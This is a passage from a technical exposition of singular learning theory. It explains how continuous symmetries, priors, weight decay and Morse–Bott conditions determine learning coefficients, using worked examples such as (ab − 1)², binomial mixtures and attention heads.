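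The coefficient is also the same at every point of an orbit, because each group element is an invertible change of coordinates that preserves K. Varadarajan and colleagues state this for attention layers. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the estimated coefficient of a ReLU network stayed constant, up to statistical error, while a rescaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. To expand the local free energy, Lau and colleagues need to assume that no solution near w* has a smaller λ than w*. Other solutions on the same orbit cannot violate this assumption, because they have the same λ.

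### The calculation for (ab − 1)²

Let K = (ab − 1)² and w* = (1, 1), and use the slice b = 1, on which a = 1 + x. Sliding along the orbit multiplies a by e^t and divides b by it:

a = e^t (1 + x), b = e^(−t).

Then ab = 1 + x, so K = x². The Jacobian determinant has absolute value 1 everywhere, so areas in the (a, b) plane equal areas in the (t, x) plane. If t runs from −T to T, the condition K ≤ ε restricts x to an interval of length 2√ε, and

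V(ε) = 4T ε^(1/2).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 1, although the model has two weights. This value of λ agrees with (d − k)/2 for d = 2 and k = 1.

In the original plane, the near-solutions form a strip between the hyperbolas ab = 1 − √ε and ab = 1 + √ε. The strip is about 2√ε/√(a² + b²) wide, so it narrows away from (1, 1). But changing t by a small amount dt moves a point a distance of √(a² + b²) dt along the curve. The two factors cancel, so each unit of t contributes the same area.

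A different slice gives a different κ but the same coefficient. On the diagonal a = b = 1 + y, the loss K is (2y + y²)², which is close to 4y² for small y, so λ is again 1/2. But the slice must cross the orbit, not be tangent to it. The line a = 1 + y, b = 1 − y is tangent to the hyperbola at (1, 1). On this line ab − 1 = −y², so K = y⁴, which would give the wrong coefficient, 1/4.

### What the premises do

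Analyticity guarantees that κ has a learning coefficient, but comparing the two volumes does not require it. Because S is flat, κ is analytic whenever K is, even if the group action is only smooth. For the non-analytic invariant loss exp(−1/(ab − 1)²), the volume is still 2T times that of the slice function exp(−1/x²), but neither volume follows a power law.

The argument needs the loss to be invariant along the orbit, because a smooth curve of solutions is not enough to count as a removed parameter. The loss x²(x² + t²) is zero exactly on the line x = 0, yet moving along that line changes the loss at other values of x. The slice through the origin at t = 0 gives x⁴ and a coefficient of 1/4, but the true values at the origin are λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The slice gives the wrong coefficient because it misses the neighbouring points of the line, where t is not zero and the loss grows like t²x² instead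 of x⁴.

The identity still holds if K is not exactly invariant but lies between two positive multiples of a function of x alone, because the volumes are still comparable. Lin proves this rule for thresholds in general. For example, x²(1 + t²) depends on t, but near the origin it lies between x² and 2x², so λ = 1/2.

For attention layers, Varadarajan and colleagues straighten the orbits with the constant-rank theorem instead of the exponential map. When A and B have full column rank, the theorem gives coordinates (u, t) in which the product ABᵀ depends only on u. They also assume that every change in the product is detectable from the data, which makes the loss comparable to |u|². Their argument therefore proves both invariance and the absence of other degeneracy. The argument with the exponential map uses only the symmetry and leaves any further degeneracy in κ, which we can study separately.

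### In what sense λ falls by half per dimension

The statement that a k-dimensional symmetry lowers λ by k/2 needs a comparison model. Three comparisons are natural, and they give different answers.

We can remove the redundancy by training only on the slice, which physicists call fixing the gauge. In the two-weight model, this means setting b = 1 and fitting a. The loss is then (a − 1)², which has one weight and λ = 1/2, the same λ as the original model with two weights. In general, the gauge-fixed model has loss κ and d − k weights instead of d, and λ(κ) = λ(K), so the symmetry doesn't lower λ relative to this model.

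In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao finds the same contrast in models that describe data as combinations of vectors from a dictionary. Replacing the dictionary with a larger one that spans the same space changes the BIC penalty but not the leading term of the log evidence (the negative free energy).

Counting orbit directions as parameters can add a large excess penalty to BIC. An attention head with embedding dimension 512 and width 64 has 65,536 query and key weights, and its symmetry has dimension 64² = 4096. At a full-rank solution that satisfies the conditions of Varadarajan and colleagues, λ is (65,536 − 4096)/2 = 30,720. BIC replaces λ with half the parameter count, which gives the correct value for the gauge-fixed head but 32,768 for the original. With a million samples, the excess penalty of 2048 log n is about 28,000 units of log-likelihood,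 although the two heads represent the same functions near the solution.

**The same loss with the orbit coordinates pinned down.** Now add |t|² to the loss, as if the data also measured the position along the orbit. The new loss κ(x) + |t|² is a sum of functions of separate variables, so the coefficients add:

λ(κ + |t|²) = λ(κ) + k/2.

The symmetric loss has a coefficient exactly k/2 lower than this loss, whatever κ is, and the same multiplicity. In the two-weight model, x² + t² has λ = 1 and x² has λ = 1/2. This comparison isolates the symmetry's contribution, and the half comes from assuming that the comparison loss grows quadratically along each orbit direction. Adding t⁴ for each direction instead of t² would raise λ by only k/4.

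The added term can be any sum of k squares p₁² + … + p_k², not only |t|², as long as the functions pᵢ vanish at w* and their derivatives along the orbit form an invertible k × k matrix. We can then use x and p₁, …, p_k as coordinates, and κ does not depend on the pᵢ. In the two-weight model, either (a − 1)² or (b − 1)² works.

**A regular model with d weights.** BIC's implicit comparison is with d/2. The shortfall is

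d/2 − λ(K) = k/2 + [(d − k)/2 − λ(κ)].

The bracket is never negative. Since κ is zero at its minimum, its gradient is zero there too, so κ(x) ≤ C|x|² for some constant C. The set where κ ≤ ε therefore contains the set where C|x|² ≤ ε, which gives λ(κ) ≤ (d − k)/2. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, quotes a version of this bound from Watanabe, in which λ ≤ d₁/2 if K vanishes whenever some d₁ of the weights take fixed values. The bound λ ≤ (d − k)/2 therefore doesn't require the symmetry, but the symmetry does reduce the exact calculation to κ. The shortfall equals k/2 only if κ is regular.

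Kurumadani works out an example in which the learning coefficient λ falls below d/2 by more than half the number of free directions. The model mixes two binomial distributions, each with two trials, and its three parameters are the two success probabilities and the mixing weight. The data come from a single binomial with success probability 1/2. When both success probabilities are 1/2, the mixing weight has no effect, so there is a line of solutions. At the point on this line with equal mixing weights, Kurumadani treats the mixing weight as a constant, resolves the singularity in the other two parameters, and finds λ = 3/4 and m = 1. Since d/2 = 3/2, the shortfall is 3/4, which is more than the 1/2 expected from one free direction.

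The extra 1/4 comes from the bracketed term in the decomposition. With two trials, the outcome probabilities are quadratic in the success probability, so the mixture depends only on the mean and variance of the success probability across its two components. Changing the mixing weight while adjusting the success probabilities to preserve both is a one-parameter symmetry, which accounts for a reduction of 1/2. Let u be the deviation of the mean from 1/2, and let v be the standard deviation, with its sign determined by which component has the larger success probability. The variance is v², so the loss is comparable to u² + v⁴, and λ(κ) = 1/2 + 1/4. The bracketed term is therefore 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

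*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives a formula for slices of this kind. If κ is quadratic in q directions and vanishes to order 2p in one more, then λ = q/2 + 1/(2p). The mixture has q = 1 and p = 2, so λ is again 3/4.

The table compares λ for four losses with a one-dimensional symmetry. The third row is the binomial mixture, and the fourth is the four-weight example from Ferry and colleagues.

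| Loss, up to constant factors | d | λ, original or gauge-fixed | λ with t² added | d/2 | Shortfall from d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (ab − 1)⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| u² + v⁴, with a free mixing weight | 3 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂)² | 4 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding t² raises λ by 1/2 in every row, but only the first row has a shortfall of exactly 1/2.

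### Priors and the volume of the orbit

One might object that the symmetry of K is not a symmetry of the whole Bayesian problem. A Gaussian prior on a and b prefers (1, 1) to (10, 1/10), so the points of the orbit are no longer equivalent. But the prior does not become more influential as data accumulate. In the coordinates (t, x), the integral that determines the free energy is

∫ e^(−nκ(x)) A(x) dx, where A(x) = ∫ φ(Φ(t, x)) |det DΦ(t, x)| dt.

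A(x) is the volume of the piece of orbit through x, weighted by the prior, and doesn't depend on n. For large n, only x near 0 contributes to the integral, so the orbit's volume adds the constant −log A(0) to the free energy, and the coefficient of log n is still λ(κ).

For K = (ab − 1)² with independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation σ on a and b, the integral is close to 0.238/√n when σ = 1 and 0.0266/√n when σ = 10, counting both branches of the hyperbola. The negative logarithms are ½ log n + 1.44 and ½ log n + 3.63. With σ = 1, the posterior density at (2, ½) is about a third of that at (1, 1) for every sample size, because the likelihood is the same at both points and only the prior differs.

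The argument requires the orbit to have finite volume. If the prior is uniform on the square where |a| and |b| are at most R, then the orbit coordinate t runs from about −log R to log R on each branch, and the volume of near-solutions grows with log R. With a uniform density over the whole plane, that volume would be infinite for every ε.

If the prior is zero at w*, the coefficient can change. A prior density proportional to (ab − 1)² near the hyperbola gives the near-solutions weight proportional to ∫ x² dx over |x| ≤ √ε, which is of order ε^(3/2), so λ rises from 1/2 to 3/2. If the density depends only on the position t along the orbit and vanishes at some t, as t² does, λ stays at 1/2 because the integral over t is still a positive constant.

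### Weight decay as part of the loss

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, can act as a prior or as part of K. A fixed Gaussian prior adds |w|²/(2σ²) once to the total loss over n samples, so its share per sample falls as 1/n. Training code usually adds a penalty μ|w|² to the average loss instead. If μ stays fixed as n grows, the total penalty nμ|w|² grows as fast as the evidence from the data, so μ|w|² belongs in K.

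For the two-weight model with 0 < μ < 1, the penalised loss is (ab − 1)² + μ(a² + b²). Writing a² + b² as (a − b)² + 2ab and completing the square in ab gives

K_μ = (ab − 1 + μ)² + μ(a − b)²

after subtraction of the minimum value 2μ − μ². This is zero only where ab = 1 − μ and a = b, so just two solutions remain, at a = b = ±√(1 − μ). The two squared expressions have independent gradients there, so they can serve as coordinates, and K_μ is a regular function of two variables with λ = 1. The penalty has replaced the hyperbola of solutions with isolated points and raised λ from 1/2 to 1.

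The coefficient rises by the same amount however small μ is, but a small μ affects the volume noticeably only at small tolerances. Around each solution, V(ε) is close to πε/(2√(μ(1 − μ))) when ε is well below μ. When ε is well above μ, the penalty still allows near-solutions along a long piece of the strip, and the volume shrinks roughly as √ε. A sample of size n corresponds to a tolerance of about 1/n, so with μ = 10⁻⁴ the effective coefficient stays near 1/2 for samples much smaller than 10,000 and is near 1 for much larger ones.

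Weight decay does not always raise λ by k/2, because it also moves the minimum, whereas |t|² does not. At μ = 1 the two solutions merge at the origin, where K_μ = (ab)² + (a − b)². Along the line a = b, K_μ grows only as a⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. For μ > 1 the origin is a regular minimum and λ is 1 again.

A weak penalty also acts slowly during training. At the minimum of K_μ, the curvature in the former orbit direction is 4μ, so gradient descent reduces a displacement in that direction at a rate proportional to μ. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyzes a similar effect for translation symmetries, which weight decay breaks softly. There, the excess risk's relaxation time diverges as the decay coefficient goes to zero and the symmetry returns.

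Weight decay preserves some symmetries. For example, the loss (a² + b² − 1)² and the weight decay penalty μ(a² + b²) are both invariant under rotations of the plane. Adding the penalty with small μ shrinks the circle of solutions from radius 1 to radius √(1 − μ/2), but the solutions still form a circle and λ is still 1/2.

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) notes that weight decay shifts every eigenvalue of the Hessian by the decay coefficient, which removes a singularity that arises when the number of samples equals the number of parameters. In linear regression, the Hessian is the same at every weight setting, so the shift makes every eigenvalue positive. In a nonlinear model, the shift may not do this, because weight decay also moves the minimum to a point where the original loss can have different curvature. On the smaller circle, the original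 loss has curvature −2μ in the tangent direction, which cancels the 2μ from the penalty and leaves zero curvature in that direction.

Two linear layers with a hidden space of width h have a symmetry group of dimension h². Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which only the group's rotations and reflections preserve, so it reduces the dimension to h(h − 1)/2. For h = 64, k falls from 4096 to 2016. If the solution has rank 64 and nothing else is degenerate before or after the penalty is added, the learning coefficient λ rises by (4096 − 2016)/2 = 1040.

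## When the quotient is regular, and where other fractions come from

For the loss (ab − 1)⁴ and the binomial mixture, λ is smaller than (d − k)/2 because the slice function κ is not quadratic in every direction. When the symmetry acts locally freely, λ equals (d − k)/2 if κ has a positive definite Hessian at the solution, and otherwise λ is strictly smaller. Values such as 1/4 and 3/8 come from directions in which the loss grows more slowly than quadratically.

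### Minimally singular losses and the Morse–Bott condition

K is minimally singular at w* if there are local coordinates in which K = u₁² + … + u_s² and the remaining d − s coordinates do not appear. Then λ = s/2 and m = 1, by the earlier volume calculation.

To use this definition directly, one has to find the coordinates. The Morse–Bott condition is equivalent and refers only to the original weights. It has two parts:

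- Near w*, the set where K = 0 is a smooth manifold.
- At w*, the Hessian of K is positive in every direction normal to that manifold.

The Hessian always vanishes in directions tangent to the manifold, because K is zero all along it. The second part therefore means that the Hessian has no other zero directions. For (ab − 1)², the zero set is a hyperbola. The Hessian there has eigenvalue 2(a² + b²) across the curve and 0 along it, so the condition holds at every solution. The loss x²y² violates the first part at the origin, where two lines of solutions cross. The loss x⁴ violates the second part because its zero set is a single point, so x is a normal direction, but the second derivative there is zero.

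*Optimal Lojasiewicz-Simon Exponents and the Intrinsic Singularities of Analytic Functionals* (2026) states the condition for the set of critical points instead of the set of zeros. For an analytic loss K, these sets coincide near a solution because Łojasiewicz's inequality (|∇K| ≥ C K^θ for some C > 0 and θ < 1) rules out nearby points where the gradient is zero and K is positive.

A sum of squares satisfies the Morse–Bott condition, and the Morse–Bott lemma gives the converse. *On the Morse-Bott property of analytic functions on Banach spaces* (2018) includes a version for complex analytic functions of d variables: if the critical set is a manifold of dimension c whose tangent space is the kernel of the Hessian, the function is a sum of d − c squares in suitable coordinates. For a real loss, the squares all have plus signs, because a minus sign would make K negative somewhere.

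### A regular quotient gives (d − k)/2

Suppose that a symmetry acts locally freely with k-dimensional orbits and that κ has a positive definite Hessian at the solution. Then κ behaves like a sum of d − k squares, so λ(κ) = (d − k)/2 and m(κ) = 1. Since K has the same coefficient and multiplicity as κ,

λ(K) = (d − k)/2 and m(K) = 1.

The solutions near w* are then exactly the nearby points of its orbit, and K grows quadratically in all d − k directions transverse to the orbit.

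We can check this condition without constructing a slice. In the coordinates (t, x), the Hessian of K at w* is the Hessian of κ bordered by k rows and columns of zeros. Changing coordinates doesn't alter the rank of the Hessian at a minimum, so the quotient is regular exactly when the Hessian of K in the original weights has rank d − k. In regression, this rank is the number of independent ways small weight changes can change the predictions to first order. The quotient is therefore regular when only the orbit directions leave the predictions unchanged to first order. Dong and Cheng include this condition in their definition of a regular weight setting.

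Take a network with three inputs, three hidden units and one output that computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)^r + a₂(w₂·x)^r + a₃(w₃·x)^r.

The network has 12 weights, and rescaling the three units gives k = 3. Assume that the aᵢ are nonzero, that the vectors wᵢ are linearly independent, and that the inputs vary enough to distinguish different polynomials. Write ℓᵢ for wᵢ·x. When r = 3, small changes to the weights add combinations of the products ℓᵢ²ℓⱼ to f. These nine products are independent, so the Hessian has rank 9 = 12 − 3 and λ = 9/2. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, obtains the same formula for functions that only full weight settings can produce, in every network with one hidden layer, activation degree at least 3, at least as many inputs as hidden units, and at least as many hidden units as outputs.

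When r = 2, the changes are combinations of only six products ℓᵢℓⱼ. The Hessian has rank 6, and λ is 3 instead of 9/2. The loss is still minimally singular, since it is comparable to the squared distance between two quadratic polynomials with six coefficients each. The formula's value of 9/2 is too high because it counts only the rescaling symmetry. Rotations can also mix squared units, which adds three dimensions to the orbit and gives λ = (12 − 6)/2 = 3.

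Such a repair is always possible for a minimally singular loss. The formula for the loss omits d − s of the coordinates, so shifting those coordinates is a locally free symmetry with a regular quotient, at least near w*. This symmetry may not have a simple description in terms of the architecture.

The formula also works for models that are not networks. Lin analyzes data on 132 schizophrenia patients, sorted into three categories by how often relatives visited them and into three by recovery time. In the nine-parameter model, each patient belongs to one of two hidden groups, and the two variables are independent within a group. The model's 3 × 3 table of probabilities is a product UVᵀ, where U and V are 3 × 2 matrices and each column of V sums to 1. Replacing U with Ug and V with V(g⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the table unchanged. An invertible 2 × 2 matrix g has four entries, but the condition on V removes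 two degrees of freedom, so k = 2. The tables of rank two form a manifold of dimension 7, and small parameter changes can move the table in any direction within it. The quotient is therefore regular and λ = (9 − 2)/2 = 7/2, which agrees with Lin's algebraic calculation.

In this example, the exact log marginal likelihood is −273.19. The approximation with λ = 7/2 gives −275.92, and BIC, which uses 9/2, gives −280.80.

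Whether the quotient is regular at a solution depends on the weights near that solution, so it can be regular even if the set of functions that the model can represent isn't smooth. In Graziani's network with 12 weights, three orbits compute the same function, and the set of representable functions is singular at that function because several smooth branches meet there. But the Jacobian has rank 8 at every weight setting on the three orbits, so Graziani finds λ = 4 and m = 1, the same values as for a typical function of the network.

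### The splitting lemma and the converse

To prove that regularity is necessary, we separate the directions in which κ is quadratic from the others. The function κ has n = d − k variables. We place the solution at the origin and let s be the rank of the Hessian of κ there. We then choose coordinates y = (y₁, …, y_s) and z = (z₁, …, z_(n−s)) so that the Hessian is positive definite in the y directions and zero in the z directions.

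For a fixed small z, κ has exactly one minimum in y near the origin. Call it c(z). The implicit function theorem guarantees that c is analytic, because the second derivatives of κ in the y directions form an invertible matrix. Define

ρ(z) = κ(c(z), z),

which is the lowest loss available at that z. Expanding κ in y around its minimum gives

κ(y, z) = ρ(z) + (y − c(z))ᵀ M(y, z) (y − c(z)),

with M positive definite near the origin. If we now use u = M^(1/2)(y − c(z)) as coordinates in place of y, we get

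κ = u₁² + … + u_s² + ρ(z).

This is the splitting lemma, and ρ is called the residual part of κ. *The Classification of Real Singularities Using SINGULAR. Part I* (2013) gives the classical form for functions with an isolated singularity, where the squares can have either sign and the residual part begins with terms of degree three or higher. Ferry and colleagues prove a version for losses comparable to a sum of squares |F|², with s equal to the rank of the Jacobian of F.

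For a loss, the residual part begins at degree four or higher. It has no quadratic terms because c(z) has no linear term and the Hessian of κ vanishes in the z directions. A cubic term would change sign between z and −z, so ρ would be negative on one side of the origin, which is impossible because ρ(z) is a value of κ and κ is never negative. Therefore ρ(z) ≤ C|z|⁴ for some constant C.

The squares and the residual part share no variables, so λ(κ) = s/2 + λ(ρ) and m(κ) = m(ρ). The set where ρ ≤ ε contains a ball of radius (ε/C)^(1/4) in n − s dimensions, whose volume is of order ε^((n−s)/4). Hence λ(ρ) ≤ (n − s)/4, and

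λ(K) ≤ s/2 + (d − k − s)/4 = (d − k + s)/4.

Each quadratic direction contributes exactly 1/2, and the other directions contribute at most 1/4 each on average. If s = d − k, the quotient is regular and λ = (d − k)/2. If s is smaller, λ is below (d − k)/2 by at least 1/4 for each missing unit of rank. Graziani proves the same bound for polynomial networks at full weight settings, and Lin proves it for sums of squares in general.

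The splitting lemma also completes the proof that Morse–Bott losses are minimally singular. Applying it to K itself instead of κ gives K = |u|² + ρ(z). The zeros of K have u = 0 and ρ(z) = 0, so they all lie in the space of z coordinates. Under the Morse–Bott condition, the dimension of the zero set equals that of the Hessian's kernel, which is the number of z coordinates. The zero set therefore fills a neighbourhood of the origin in that space, so ρ is identically zero. *Optimal Lojasiewicz-Simon Exponents* gives this criterion in a more general setting that allows infinite-dimensional variables.

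If there is only one z coordinate, ρ is either identically zero or comparable to z^(2p) for some p ≥ 2, which is the case Shirodkar's formula covers. With more z coordinates, many other fractions are possible.

### A free symmetry with λ = 1/4

One might expect a freely acting symmetry to guarantee that λ is a multiple of 1/2, since each orbit direction removes exactly one half. A single neuron with a squared activation shows that it doesn't. The neuron computes f(x) = a(bx)², and the target function is zero, so K is proportional to a²b⁴ and the solutions are the two coordinate axes. The scaling

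(a, b) → (a/t², tb), with t > 0,

leaves ab² unchanged. At a solution with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, it moves a, so it acts freely there and k = 1. The formula (d − k)/2 would give 1/2.

The line a = 1 crosses the orbit of (1, 0), and K is proportional to b⁴ on this line, so λ = 1/4. We can confirm this from the volume. If K = a²b⁴ and a runs from 1/2 to 3/2, then K ≤ ε when |b| ≤ ε^(1/4)/√a, and the area of this region is about 2.07 ε^(1/4).

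The symmetry still lowers λ by the usual 1/2, since adding a square that pins down the position along the orbit would raise λ from 1/4 to 3/4. The 1/4 comes entirely from the slice, because the output depends on b through b², so its derivative with respect to b vanishes at b = 0. A coefficient of 1/4 therefore doesn't imply that the symmetry fixes the solution.

On the other axis, where a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the same scaling acts freely and the slice function is proportional to a², so the quotient is regular and λ = 1/2. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) divides the zero set of a loss into strata on which λ and m are constant, with products of two even powers as an example. For a²b⁴, one stratum is the line b = 0, including the origin, with λ = 1/4, and the other is the rest of the line a = 0, with λ = 1/2. The multiplicity m is 1 on both. A symmetry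 can move a solution only within its stratum.

For an activation of degree r, Graziani finds λ = 1/(2r) when the target is zero and 1/2 for every nonzero target that the neuron can represent at interior weights. At a finite sample size, the change from 1/4 to 1/2 for a squared activation is gradual. If the target is δx² with δ small, K is proportional to (ab² − δ)². When √ε is much larger than δ, the target barely affects which weights satisfy K ≤ ε, and the volume near (1, 0) still scales roughly as ε^(1/4). With ε = 1/n, a target with δ = 0.01 behaves much like a zero target until n is around 10,000.

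Deeper networks can have much smaller fractions, with or without a symmetry. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, study networks that apply the same 2 × 2 weight matrix at every layer. The matrix has diagonal entries θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂², both off-diagonal entries are θ₁², and the target is again zero. With one layer, the loss is comparable to

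(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴.

The function x² + y⁴ is zero only at the origin, so there is no orbit. The quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to λ and the quartic direction contributes 1/4, giving λ = 3/4. With squared activations between the layers, the learning coefficients for depths two to five are 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. Murfet and colleagues acknowledge that a fractional value of 2λ may be disconcerting, but argue that it is the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters.

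### A smooth line of solutions is not enough

In the neuron example, the line b = 0 is smooth near (1, 0), so the loss violates only the second part of the Morse–Bott condition. The same is true of Kurumadani's binomial mixture, which has three parameters, a line of solutions, and λ = 3/4, whereas (d − k)/2 = 1. Its loss is comparable to u² + v⁴, so the Hessian has rank 1 at every nearby solution on the line, but a regular quotient would require rank 2.

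If K vanishes whenever d₁ of the weights take fixed values, Watanabe's bound gives λ ≤ d₁/2. In the mixture, K vanishes when the two success probabilities are fixed at 1/2, so λ ≤ 1. According to Kurumadani, most points of a solution set are smooth, so the bound applies widely, but it is exact only if the loss grows quickly enough away from the flat set.

The binomial mixture has a symmetry along its line of solutions, so λ is the same all along it. Without a symmetry, λ can change from point to point even on a straight line. Consider

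K = x²(x² + t⁴).

The zero set is the line x = 0. Near a point on this line with t = t₀ ≠ 0, the loss is approximately t₀⁴x², so the Morse–Bott condition holds and λ = 1/2. At the origin, the Hessian is zero.

We can find λ at the origin by estimating the area where K ≤ ε. For |t| below ε^(1/8), the x⁴ term limits |x| to about ε^(1/4), so this region has area of order ε^(1/8) · ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/8). For larger |t|, the x²t⁴ term limits |x| to about √ε/t², and integrating this from t = ε^(1/8) to 1 also gives an area of order ε^(3/8). Therefore λ = 3/8 and m = 1. Watanabe's bound gives 1/2, and restricting K to the line t = 0 gives 1/4, so neither equals λ at the origin.

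A diagram called the Newton polygon gives the same answer. Each term of x⁴ + x²t⁴ is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its exponents, here (4, 0) and (2, 4). The segment between them crosses the diagonal at (8/3, 8/3), and λ is the reciprocal of that coordinate, 3/8. This method can fail if the coordinates are badly chosen. For Lin's example (x + y)² + y⁴, the polygon crosses the diagonal at (1, 1), which would give λ = 1, but the correct value is 3/4. Using x + y as a coordinate fixes the problem. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues finds such changes of coordinates for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients.

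No continuous symmetry can move the origin along the line in this example. Since λ is constant on orbits and the origin is the only solution nearby with λ = 3/8, every symmetry close to the identity must leave it in place. Away from the origin, the function u = x√(x² + t⁴) can replace x as a local coordinate. Because K = u², shifting t with u held fixed is a local symmetry. But on the line x = 0, the derivative of u with respect to x is t², which vanishes at the origin, so u is not a valid coordinate there.

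This problem is visible in the complex solution set but not in the real one. Over the complex numbers, x² + t⁴ factors as (x + it²)(x − it²), so K also vanishes on the curves x = ±it². Both curves meet the line x = 0 at the origin.

The exponent of t controls how much the origin lowers λ. For x²(x² + t^(2q)) with q ≥ 1, the same calculation gives λ = (q + 1)/(4q) at the origin. This equals 1/2 for q = 1, with m = 2, and approaches 1/4 as q grows. For every q, the real solutions form the same straight line, and λ = 1/2 on it away from the origin.

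Larsson points out that Li and colleagues, in earlier work on the noisy dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, assume that the zero set is a smooth manifold with a nondegenerate Hessian in the normal directions. This is the Morse–Bott condition at every solution, so their result does not cover x²(x² + t⁴) or the binomial mixture.

### A multiple of one half does not prove regularity

A coefficient such as 1/2 or 3 does not show that the quotient is regular, because two quartic directions contribute as much as one quadratic direction. The loss x⁴ + y⁴, with a free third variable, has λ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and m = 1, the same as x² with two free variables. The four-weight example from Ferry and colleagues has λ = 1, but its slice contains a crossing, which can be detected only from m = 2. Ferry and colleagues also quote a formula for products of two matrices in which λ is a multiple of 1/2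 even when the product is rank-deficient.

A loss can reach equality in Watanabe's bound without being Morse–Bott. One example is K = x²(x² + t₁² + t₂²), whose zeros form the plane x = 0. The bound gives λ ≤ 1/2. For small ε, K ≤ ε restricts |x| to about √ε/r at distance r from the origin of the plane. The circle at that distance has length 2πr, so the factors of r cancel, and the volume over the unit disc is about 4π√ε. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at the origin, as at every other point of the plane. But K is not Morse–Bott at the origin, because its Hessian is zero there and has rank 1 elsewhere on the plane.

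The residual part adds to λ unless it is identically zero, so a loss is minimally singular exactly when λ = s/2, where s is the rank of the Hessian. The quotient is regular exactly when s also equals d − k. In the table, k is the dimension of the orbit through the solution under the symmetry named or discussed above, and the last two rows use only rescalings.

| Loss and solution | d | k | s | (d − k)/2 | λ | Minimally singular |
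|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² at (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| a²b⁴ at a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | no |
| Binomial mixture | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | no |
| x²(x² + t⁴) at the origin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/8 | no |
| x²(x² + t₁² + t₂²) at the origin | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | no |
| x⁴ + y⁴, with a free variable | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| Three cubic units | 12 | 3 | 9 | 9/2 | 9/2 | yes |
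| Three squared units | 12 | 3 | 6 | 9/2 | 3 | yes |

The same difference can affect the speed of gradient descent near the solution. For a minimally singular loss, Łojasiewicz's inequality holds with θ = 1/2, so |∇K|² is at least a constant times K. Under gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, K decreases at the rate |∇K|² and therefore falls exponentially. If the residual part is not identically zero, its lowest-order terms have some degree q ≥ 4. Along a typical ray, the residual part grows as the qth power of the distance, and its gradient grows no faster than the (q − 1)th power. So θ must be at least 1 − 1/q, which is at least 3/4. For K = x⁴, gradient flow gives a loss of about 1/(64T²) after a long time T. The losses x² and x⁴ + y⁴ both have λ = 1/2, but gradient flow reduces the first exponentially and the second only as a power of time.

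## Where the action stops being free: fixed points and rank-deficient factors

At some solutions, a continuous family of group elements leaves the weights unchanged. The orbit then has a smaller dimension than the group, so (d − k)/2 is larger than it would be for a free action, but the learning coefficient λ need not be. For the matrix products in attention heads, low-rank adapters and linear networks, λ stays the same or falls when the target loses rank, because the solution set grows while the orbits shrink.

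### Fixed points

The orbit of a fixed point is the point itself, so k = 0 and the rule gives no reduction below d/2, though λ can still be lower depending on the loss.

The losses x² + y² and (x² + y²)² are both invariant under rotations of the plane and zero only at the origin, which every rotation fixes. For x² + y², λ = 1, which is d/2. For (x² + y²)², the set where K ≤ ε is a disc of radius ε^(1/4) and area πε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. Subtracting the group's dimension from the number of weights and halving also gives 1/2, but this is a coincidence, since (x² + y²)³ has the same symmetry and λ = 1/3. Every analytic loss with this symmetry is a power series in x² + y² near the origin, and if its lowest power is p, then λ = 1/p there.

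The scaling (a, b) → (ta, b/t) also fixes the origin. The loss a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2 there, because two lines of solutions cross. Any analytic loss with this symmetry is a power series in ab, so its quadratic part is a multiple of ab. If the loss is zero at the origin and never negative, that multiple must be zero, because ab takes both signs near the origin. The Hessian at the origin therefore vanishes, and the lowest power of ab is an even number q, which gives λ = 1/q and m = 2. So the scaling symmetry rules out λ = d/2 at its fixed point, whereas the rotation symmetry allows it.

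This difference comes from compactness. Averaging |w|² over a compact group that acts linearly gives an invariant positive definite quadratic form, so a loss with that symmetry can always have a regular minimum at a fixed point. No positive definite form is invariant under a scaling that stretches some weights and shrinks others without limit.

Nearby solutions also limit λ at a fixed point. *Geometry of the fibers of the multiplication map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) lists lower semicontinuity as a general property of λ. This means that at a limit of solutions, λ can be smaller than at the solutions approaching it, but not larger, because any ball around the limit contains small balls around some of those solutions and so contains at least as much volume with K ≤ ε. If solutions with k-dimensional orbits approach a fixed point, λ is therefore at most (d − k)/2 there, even though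 the fixed point's own orbit has dimension zero. For a²b², the scaling moves (3, 0) along the axis towards the origin, and λ is 1/2 all along the way. Rotations of the plane can't produce this effect, because a nonzero power series in x² + y² can't vanish on arbitrarily small circles.

A hidden unit whose weights are all zero is a fixed point of its rescaling symmetry. Suppose a network consists of one ReLU unit with three inputs, five outputs and no bias. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is zero, then K = |u|²|v|²/4, where u holds the three incoming weights and v the five outgoing ones. For a product of two functions of separate variables, λ is the smaller of their two coefficients, and if they tie, the multiplicities add. The coefficients of |u|² and |v|² are 3/2 and 5/2, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1 at u = v = 0, whereas d/2 = 4.

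If u = 0 and v is not zero, the rescaling acts freely, so (d − k)/2 is 7/2, but λ is 3/2. Most of the reduction from d/2 comes from directions outside the orbit, because when u = 0, v can move in five independent directions without leaving the solution set, and only one of them lies along the orbit.

### The query–key product

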